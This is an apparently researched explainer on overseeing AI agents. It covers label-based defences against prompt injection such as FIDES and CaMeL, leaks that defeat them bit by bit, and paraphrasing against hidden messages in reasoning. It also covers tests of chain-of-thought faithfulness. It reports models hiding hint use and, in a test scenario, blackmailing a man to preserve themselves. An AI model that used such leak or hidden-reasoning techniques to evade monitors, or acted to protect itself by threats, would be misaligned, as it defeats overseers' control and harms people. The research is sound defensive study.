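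2. If adding a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model chooses the next tool call and can pass on the variable by name. Ordinary software fills in the contents.
4. To learn something about hidden text, the planning model sends a question to a quarantined model, which can read the text but has no tools. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the labels of everything the quarantined model read.
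5. The planning model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.
6. Before a tool runs, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and on its arguments. It blocks a consequential action if the labels are untrusted, and it blocks a message if any recipient lacks permission to read the contents.

The call and its arguments can have different labels. A policy might require both the recipient and the decision to send a message to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

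CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), makes its plan before any untrusted data arrives. It refines the dual-LLM pattern, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes as a privileged model that has tools but never processes untrusted data, paired with a quarantined model that processes the data but has no tools. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks a label for each value, and refuses any call that would break the tool's policy. Injected text can change the values that pass through the program, but it can't normally add steps.

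Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking, including a version of a problem that dates from the 1970s. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is small. If the balance is large, the change never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret, and the program can send an email that depends on the flag. Another leak comes from the loop that reruns failed programs, because CaMeL doesn't track that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

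LLMbda runs the loop and the model calls inside a single interpreter. Its developers used the proof checker Lean to prove that it satisfies a form of non-interference. The theorem allows for programs that never finish. If two runs differ only in their secrets and each fails to finish 10% of the time, the probability of any visible result can differ between them by at most 10 percentage points.

FIDES deliberately guarantees less about secrets. It blocks direct copying of them, but an observer might still infer something about them from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that full non-interference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

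### Labelling the invoice

Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent to pay today's invoice if it is genuine, and company policy requires every part of a payment to be trusted.

| Data | Who could have influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | The clerk | Trusted |
| The emailed invoice, with its amount and account number | Anyone | Untrusted |
| The purchase order | Purchasing staff | Trusted |
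| The bank account in the supplier record | Finance staff | Trusted |
| The verdict that the invoice is genuine | Anyone, because it depends on the invoice | Untrusted |

In an ordinary agent, once the invoice enters the conversation, it taints the payment call. The software treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, even an account number copied correctly from the supplier record, because it can't tell whether the number came from the record or the email. The policy therefore blocks every payment, legitimate or not.

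A FIDES-style agent could keep the invoice in a variable and take the account number from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order. Every field in the payment call is then trusted. Only the verdict is still untrusted, and it taints the decision to make the call.

All of this depends on correct labels. If suppliers can edit their bank details through a web portal, the account field should be labelled untrusted. If the company labels it trusted, the policy engine will let a false account number through.

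### What enforcement costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, plus a set of planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without its policy checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

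| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The simple average of task completion over the four environments is about 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasise FIDES's gain of 8 points over the ordinary agent with checks, but a company that switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES would lose about 34. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

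The perfect security score is also slightly inflated. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field labelled trusted. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

One task that FIDES completed shows what the guarantee covers. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The description of the transaction was untrusted, so FIDES hid it from the model. The model guessed from the amount alone that the transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. The guarantee still held, because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

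Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks off and on. Turning the checks on cut the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Every attack failed in the runs that finished with the checks on. Garby and colleagues also cite another 2026 system, TypeGuard, whose score on the Slack tasks fell from 15 out of 21 to 8 when its developers enabled policies.

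The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing labels throughout. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 points or more. Randori practises its plan on artificial data, which can't taint the plan, before running it on the real account. The plan may also contain endorsements, which are instructions to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted. The model writes these before it sees any outside data. When the researchers removed this option, the score with Qwen3.7-plus dropped from 75% to 62.5%, so some of Randori's advantage comes from being allowed to relax the rule.

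Across three models, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Because the user had let the file's writer decide the payment, a defense based on labels can't separate this attack from the task, and blocking it would also block the honest request.

Later systems mostly change where the tracking happens. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) checks tool calls as they leave the agent, in code that the agent can't influence. The check considers every record the agent has read, so rewording a secret doesn't remove its label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reconstructs the flows after a run, on the grounds that conventional tracking loses track of data when a model paraphrases it or lets it steer a later action. The approach has also reached commercial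 software, with Microsoft (2026) releasing FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May.

### How many bits get through

The accounts agent still needs an exception for its untrusted verdict. One way to make the exception less risky is to limit how much information the verdict can carry. A field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no field carries 1 bit and a field with four values carries 2. By contrast, 500 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to

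500 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 500 × 15.6 ≈ 7,800 bits

Real prose carries much less information than the maximum for its length, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) reports about 0.6 bits of randomness per character in answers that a small Llama 2 model wrote to general instructions. Even at that rate, a page of text can hold a detailed instruction that wouldn't fit in a yes-or-no field.

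FIDES can include a value's type in its label. A policy could then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text, though Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents around the same idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their shopping agent never reads customer reviews. A quarantined model reads them and gives each one two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Each review can therefore produce only 121 combinations of scores, or just under 7 bits. The agent uses the median scores, so one malicious review has little effect.

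The range of permitted values matters as much as the type, because an integer of unlimited size can encode an entire book. Small channels also add up when they are used repeatedly, so one-bit verdicts on 1,000 invoices carry up to 1,000 bits in total. The CaMeL retry leak relied on the same kind of repetition.

But a narrow channel can still do serious damage. One bit can choose between paying and not paying, whether the sum is €10 or €10 million. The width limits how many outcomes an attacker, or an unreadable computation, can choose between. If the agent responds to each permitted value *v* with an action *a*(*v*), then

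worst possible harm = the maximum, over all permitted *v*, of harm(*a*(*v*))

Reducing the number of values lowers this maximum only if it happens to remove the worst action, so the overseer also has to restrict the actions. Suppose that, whatever the verdict, the agent can pay only accounts the company has paid before, and only up to the amount on an open purchase order. The agent then pays a known supplier too early or for goods that never arrived if the verdict is wrongly "genuine", and delays a payment if it is wrongly "not genuine".

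The AgentDojo results suggest that much of the protection comes from restricting actions. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needed a tool call or file access that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan in advance usually defeats these attacks without any labels. Restricting actions can also reduce task completion only slightly. *Sapien* (2026) describes an agent restricted by a policy engine that completed between one and five fewer of 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent, depending on the model. Many of its failures came from writing the policy before seeing the data, for instance by leaving out a tool that the task turned out to need.

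### Narrowing free text by paraphrasing it

An agent's chain of thought can't shrink to a four-valued field and still be useful. Roger and Greenblatt studied limiting the information it can carry in another way, by having a second model rewrite the text. They were worried about encoded reasoning, in which the choice of words carries information that a reader would miss. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned a simple form of it through training and then did better on a task it did poorly when answering directly.

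"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" tests paraphrasing as a defence against hidden messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper treats as too weak to read such messages, paraphrased answers from the stronger GPT-4 and other models while keeping their meaning. Almost all of the paper's own hiding schemes got fewer than 2 bits per answer through the paraphrase, or about 3 bits per kilobyte. At roughly four characters per token, 500 tokens would then carry about 6 hidden bits. This estimate is based only on the schemes tested, so a more capable model might find a better one.

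On mathematics questions the paraphrased answers were nearly as good as the originals, but on general instructions paraphrasing reduced performance by 8%. The researchers estimated that paraphrasing would add 5% to the price of GPT-4's output and 50% to the delay. Paraphrasing works badly where the content itself involves an arbitrary choice, such as which example to give or which of two function calls to put first. A weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether it can safely change the choice.

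Paraphrasing removes only what is hidden in the wording. If the accounts agent falsely writes that the amount matches the purchase order, a good paraphrase will repeat the falsehood, and Roger and Greenblatt say their method does not make reasoning more faithful. The agent must also continue from the paraphrase alone, because the stored activations from its original text would otherwise preserve the hidden content. Even then, 6 bits of hidden information are still enough to choose among 64 suppliers.

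### Where the labels stop

Labels attach to data outside the model. Inside a forward pass, anything in the context may affect anything that comes after it, and nobody can yet follow a label through that computation with any precision. FIDES therefore gives each reply the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, so one untrusted sentence taints the rest of the conversation even if the model ignored it.

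Security engineers call the resulting spread of restrictions label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of communicating agents, without using language models. With five agents, and sensitive data entering at 4 of a task's 20 tool calls, the share of tainted calls was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages went through a central agent than when agents had direct links. Spreading the work over more agents reduced the taint, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated label creep, but the simulation made this result likely by assuming that agents never forget and that nobody can relax a label.

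Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can't close the gap. Trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same network, so a classifier that tries to tell them apart from their activations has a minimum error rate of

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV measures how far apart the two sets of activations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Perfect separation is possible only if they never overlap. For activations deep in the network, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and don't prove it, and even a proof would not indicate how often an attack succeeds. Their result is a good reason not to promise perfect protection from training alone. They exempt designs with an enforced barrier, such as separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, or policy engines outside the model.

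A barrier can also operate inside the forward pass. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a mask that stops the model from attending to a chosen stretch of text, so the activations elsewhere are the same whatever that text contains. This gives non-interference within the network, but it also prevents the model from judging the masked text, such as an invoice.

A different gap matters more when the concern is the model's own hidden reasoning. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, so they treat its replies to trusted inputs as trusted, whatever happened in the forward passes. If training has left the accounts agent with an unstated preference for one supplier, its payments to that supplier will still be labeled trusted. An overseer who doubts the model could label all its output untrusted, but would then need narrow fields and a short list of permitted actions for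 every decision the model makes.

### Splitting the context and deriving the answer afresh

A developer can stop an opaque step from tainting everything after it by running that step in a separate context and returning only a small typed result. LLMbda has two commands for this. "Fork" runs part of a program in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, and "clear" empties the conversation. A quarantined model can then read the invoice without leaving any of the invoice's text in the main conversation.

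The main agent must still do useful work with very little information. Jacob and colleagues tried this with an agent that fixes software bugs, where an attacker might hide instructions in the bug report.

1. A quarantined agent reads the report, explores the code and returns a bug category, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places given as file numbers and line numbers.
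2. A planning agent that has never seen the report takes this list and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible plans in ordinary English.
3. A quarantined judge, which may read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. A choice among three carries about 1.6 bits.
4. A final agent starts again from another clean copy of the code, with the chosen plan and the list, and writes the fix.

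The plan is free text, but a model wrote it from the restricted list and the clean code, so no sentence from the attacker can reach it. The planted attack succeeded 98.9% of the time against an ordinary agent and never against the protected one. However, the share of bugs fixed with GPT-5.2 fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because real bug reports contain useful explanations that categories and line numbers leave out. In the simpler shopping and calendar tasks, the protected agents did about as well as the unprotected ones. Designing the bug report format also took considerable trial and error.

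The accounts agent is closer to the simpler tasks. A quarantined model could read the emailed invoice and return a yes-or-no verdict and a choice from the company's list of open purchase orders. With 64 open orders, this output would carry at most 7 bits. A second agent that had never seen the email would then look up the order and the supplier record, work out the payment, and write its reasons from those sources. A reviewer could check each figure against a record whose origin is known.

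The fresh agent would still rely on the quarantined model's verdict. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can mislead a quarantined model into returning false information in the correct format. A convincing forged invoice for a real order could lead the model to answer "yes", and the company would pay its real supplier for goods that had not arrived.

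## Experiments that change the reasoning text

Restricting what a verdict can affect limits the damage from a bad one, but an overseer may also want to know what produced the verdict. The wording of the reasoning can't settle that, so researchers change part of the question or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too.

### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the question rather than the reasoning text. The researcher asks the question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a hint flips 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning describes using it in 12 of those 30. The disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them.

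Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern without ever mentioning it, even when it led them to a wrong answer that they then defended in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

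In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They put an explicit answer in the prompt and counted how often the model acknowledged it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. For DeepSeek-R1, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59% with one kind of cue and 0% with another, while *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 75%. The rates also depend on which text the researcher reads. In *Lie to Me*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers, so an overseer who received only the answers would have missed every acknowledgement. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 99% and 80%. The figures for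 both models are rough because they come from keyword counts, but counting errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points.

A switched answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the switch, either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second round had included a hint, a test that ignored chance variation would have counted those 16 as cases of hidden influence. In the example above, if 10 of the 30 flips would have happened anyway and all 12 admissions came from the other 20, the real disclosure rate is 60%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends that faithfulness tests allow for this randomness and not rely on single runs.

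Hint tests are also becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that better models fall for hints less often, which leaves few switched answers to examine. METR had the same problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which, without special prompting, ignored many clues more than 85% of the time.

### Cutting the text short and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself. They had a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model answer multiple-choice questions from eight datasets and sampled its reasoning 100 times per question. Most samples were three to six sentences long.

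In the truncation test, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked for an immediate answer, and checked whether it matched the original answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after six, the last five probably had little effect on the answer. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued reasoning from there.

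The score for each test is the area above a curve that plots the share of answers that stayed the same against the amount of original reasoning kept. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it depended more on the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
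| Logic from a civil service exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed more than 60% of the model's answers on the algebra problems, but less than 10% on the easy science questions. The logic questions were unusual because the model's answers depended on its reasoning even though the reasoning barely made them more accurate. Larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's.

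One algebra problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned four or more. The researchers' second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning text. The original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, found that 6% was not among the options, and chose a wrong one. This is good evidence that the model was using its reasoning text, because the altered figure changed its calculation and led to a wrong answer.

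### When the model repairs the edit

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because newer reasoning models often detect damage to their reasoning text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning, made one of seven changes to the text, and let each model continue eight times. The changes included a correct step from another model, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and the start of an unrelated train of thought. All nine models had previously solved every problem in the test.

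The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, though the smallest did worst. The models' text often showed how they recovered. After the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into a puzzle about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the passage was unrelated to its problem and returned to the puzzle. Expressions of doubt became more common after most edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

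So an unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the text, or that it read the text closely enough to catch the error. The length of the reasoning gives some indication of which happened. The Wikipedia paragraph made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer, which would not be expected if the model had ignored the text.

Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question and found almost no loss of accuracy, so the wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing did more consistent harm than any of their other edits, even though it preserved the meaning. The comparison is a little unfair, because paraphrasing rewrote all the reasoning up to the point of intervention, while the other edits changed only one step. Their paraphraser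 had also removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt before the edit and about 8% afterwards. When the paraphrasing came early, several models cut their reasoning by about 60%. A paraphrase that lowers accuracy may therefore have done so by making the model check its work less, rather than by removing hidden information.

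### Resampling from each sentence

Resampling avoids inserting text that the model did not write. The researcher cuts the recorded reasoning short and lets the model finish it many times, as Du and colleagues did with the geometry problem. To see what effect a sentence has, the researcher compares continuations that start just after it with continuations that start just before it.

Suppose the accounts agent requests payment in 90% of runs that keep the sentence "The amount matches the purchase order" and in 88% of runs without it. The sentence seems to have little effect on the decision. But if each figure comes from 100 runs, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Detecting a 2-point effect reliably would take nearly 4,000 runs of each kind.

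Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran 100 continuations from every sentence in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, which averaged 144 sentences each. The model often replaced a deleted sentence with one that meant the same thing, so they counted only continuations whose replacement differed in meaning. They then defined

importance(*S*) = D( answers with *S* replaced ‖ answers with *S* kept )

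where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. The payment example, with 88% and 90%, gives about 0.002.

Truncation and resampling give different results about which sentences matter most. When Bogdan and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, calculations seemed most important, because the answer changed once the model had done the sum. Under resampling, plans and changes of direction had more effect. Once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the sum even if the researcher deletes a line of it.

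A deleted idea can also return several sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore removed an idea repeatedly until it stayed out, and measured its importance only in the runs where it was gone. They tested this on a scenario in which an AI agent can protect itself by threatening to expose a man's affair. Four models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before resorting to blackmail. These sentences disappeared after one to four removals and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly the same as the payment sentence above. Sentences in which the models planned the threat were more important. A monitor that flagged the survival sentences would have caught the blackmail but misidentified its cause.

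Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. When they instead searched the model's own resampled continuations for sentences with the same meaning, some of those sentences eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments with handwritten edits may therefore have understated how much models rely on their reasoning.

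### Finding where the outcome becomes fixed

Resampling can also locate an opaque segment. An overseer cuts the agent's reasoning after each sentence, runs 100 continuations from every cut, and finds the point from which nearly all of them reach the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues treat an answer as settled when more than 98% do. The overseer then checks whether the text up to that point gives a sufficient reason for the answer. Here is how this might look for the invoice, with invented numbers.

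| Latest sentence | Continuations that request payment |
|---|---|
| None yet | 52 of 100 |
| "The invoice is for €4,200." | 54 of 100 |
| "The order number is on file." | 61 of 100 |
| "The invoice looks genuine." | 99 of 100 |

The verdict determines whether the invoice is paid, but an order number on file does not prove that the invoice is genuine. The deciding factor came into play as the agent wrote the last sentence, and it does not appear in the text. It could be something in the email that the agent never mentioned, or it could be chance, because a model picks its words partly at random and wrote a different verdict in some of the other runs. To tell these apart, the overseer would have to change the email and repeat the test.

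If the agent requested payment in 99 of 100 runs before writing any reasoning, it decided first and reasoned afterward. This doesn't necessarily indicate bad intent, since the documents might make the answer obvious, but the overseer should then examine the documents rather than the agent's account of them.

Sometimes a hint's influence is spread across the reasoning instead of entering at a single point. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer without appearing in its reasoning. They copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and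 whether to go back and check, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. An overseer who looked for a sudden jump, or who checked each sentence for accuracy, would miss this kind of influence.

### Telling the failures apart

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine several edits to diagnose what is wrong with a piece of reasoning. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its original answer after its original reasoning, and *q* the probability of that answer after an edit. When the edit removes the reasoning, or replaces it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task, the score is

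(log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

For paraphrasing they reverse the sign, so harm from the edit gives a negative score. They expect these patterns:

| What the model is doing | Remove the text | Replace it | Paraphrase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the text normally | Positive | Positive | Near 0 |
| Using a private code in the wording | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Using the extra forward passes but not the words | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
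| Justifying an answer it already had | Near 0 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

To check this, the researchers trained versions of a small open model to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Each edit detected the fault it was designed for, although the paraphrasing signal weakened during training. The test for after-the-fact justification was rather easy because they had put the correct answer in the prompt and left it there when they removed the reasoning, so the model was almost certain to repeat it.

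The formula also exaggerates small changes when the model is confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.83. A fall from 90% to 10% gives only a slightly higher score, 0.91. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each model with its own earlier scores, but a single high score is a poor measure of how much the reasoning mattered. A negative paraphrasing score is also weak evidence of a code, given the results for models whose reasoning lost its expressions of doubt.

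### Whether unfaithful text is still useful

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation. In their view, an explanation must follow sound steps, affect the answer, and include all the relevant causes, and written reasoning can fail on any of these. One model they describe calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. They think people should still read the text but not rely on it without a separate check.

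METR replies that this standard is higher than monitoring needs. Like Korbak, it thinks that the text should be informative whenever the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, and that the hints in earlier tests were so simple that the model could use them without writing anything.

METR therefore made the hints harder. It wrote 131 hints, some of which gave the answer outright while others required arithmetic or counting letters. It attached them to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and whose whole-number answers were hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the hint, METR found three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned a hint.

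A monitor that saw only the problem, the reasoning and the answer caught 99.3% of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It caught about 99% even when the clues were so easy that the model needed no reasoning. Prompting the models to conceal their work did not change the result for hard clues.

These results are strong, but the set-up was artificial. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The honest solutions also came from easier problems with different prompts, so the monitor may have used those differences to identify them. METR expects the reasoning text to reveal little about simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's ethnicity influence a hiring decision. Macar and colleagues studied such a case, in which a model assessed identical résumés under different names. The names affected the path of its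 reasoning, but reasoning in such tests almost never mentions ethnicity or gender.

Mayne and colleagues judge explanations by how well they help someone predict the model. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar question, once with the first model's explanation and once without. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

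(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has achieved 30% of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. The result held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

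But much of that gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained this choice by a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were exchanged.

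METR's argument is more convincing for long, difficult misbehaviour, where a monitor needs to read only enough of the reasoning to recognise the misbehaviour. Barez's team is more convincing on the accounts agent's easy decisions, because a company that pays based on the agent's stated reason is treating that reason as an explanation. METR suggests making misbehaviour harder, for instance by questioning two copies of a model separately so that they would have to coordinate any lie. That might expose an agent that lies about an invoice, but two copies with the same unstated preference for a supplier could agree without coordinating.

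### Redundant causes and the cost of testing

Deleting one reason at a time can miss reasons that are each enough to produce the same decision. Suppose the accounts agent pays if the supplier is familiar or if the order matches. When both are true, removing either leaves the payment unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Barez and colleagues give a similar example inside the network, where a model might simultaneously recall that the square root of 144 is 12, calculate it, and recognise the pattern from similar problems. Testing every combination of reasons would find these overlaps in the text, but ten reasons have 1,024 combinations. It would still miss alternative routes that don't appear in the text.

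Resampling requires too many runs to be used before every action. *Thought Anchors* used about 288,000 continuations to study 20 solutions. An invoice with 20 sentences of reasoning would need 2,000, each run in a simulated copy of the payment system so that the test didn't pay anyone. Liu and colleagues say that their scores take little enough computation to calculate while a model is in use, since they need only a few probabilities per answer, but a company would need access to those probabilities. It could use the scores to choose unusual payments for closer inspection, and resample only for those payments and for tests before the agent goes into service.

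## Experiments that take the written reasoning away

Removing an agent's written reasoning altogether shows what the model can do without it, whereas editing the reasoning shows whether a particular answer depended on it. This matters for oversight because a model that can do a task without writing can also do it without leaving a trace in its writing. If the accounts agent can recognise a forged invoice without writing, any reasoning it does write may still explain how it did so, but an overseer can't count on that. If the agent succeeds only when allowed to write, it must have done some of the work in the text.

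The results of such a test are best read as a lower bound on what a model can do without written reasoning. Solving a problem this way shows that the model has the ability, but a model may fail only because the format is unfamiliar.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

METR popularised measuring AI agents by their time horizon, how long a person typically needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors applied this measure to models answering without written reasoning, which they prevented with prompts and restrictions on the output format. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use, and safety-related subjects such as scheming and hidden messages.

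For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a person needs. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

Some benchmarks already had human times, and the researchers ran small trials to get times for others. For the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which is a weakness, although the trend was similar when they kept only the measured times. They also used a second difficulty scale that doesn't involve people. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, try each question eight times, and measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

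GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Measured in tokens, it doubled every 437 days. Extending the trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

These figures are rough. The interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so "three minutes" is a central guess. Some of the questions also test recall, and a model can instantly recall an obscure fact that a person would have to look up.

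METR's horizon for software tasks, where models can reason in text, doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast as the horizon without written reasoning. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later progress came from written reasoning. That was fairly good news for monitoring, since the range of tasks that models could do only with written reasoning was growing faster than the range they could do without it.

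### What models can do with meaningless tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, may still give a model extra forward passes when it writes no reasoning. The filler is the same for every question, so it gives a reader no information about the answer.

Early results suggested that models could not use filler tokens in place of written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots in 2023 and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after special training on problems that split into parallel parts. Greenblatt then found that newer models benefit without this training. With 300 tokens of counting as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34%.

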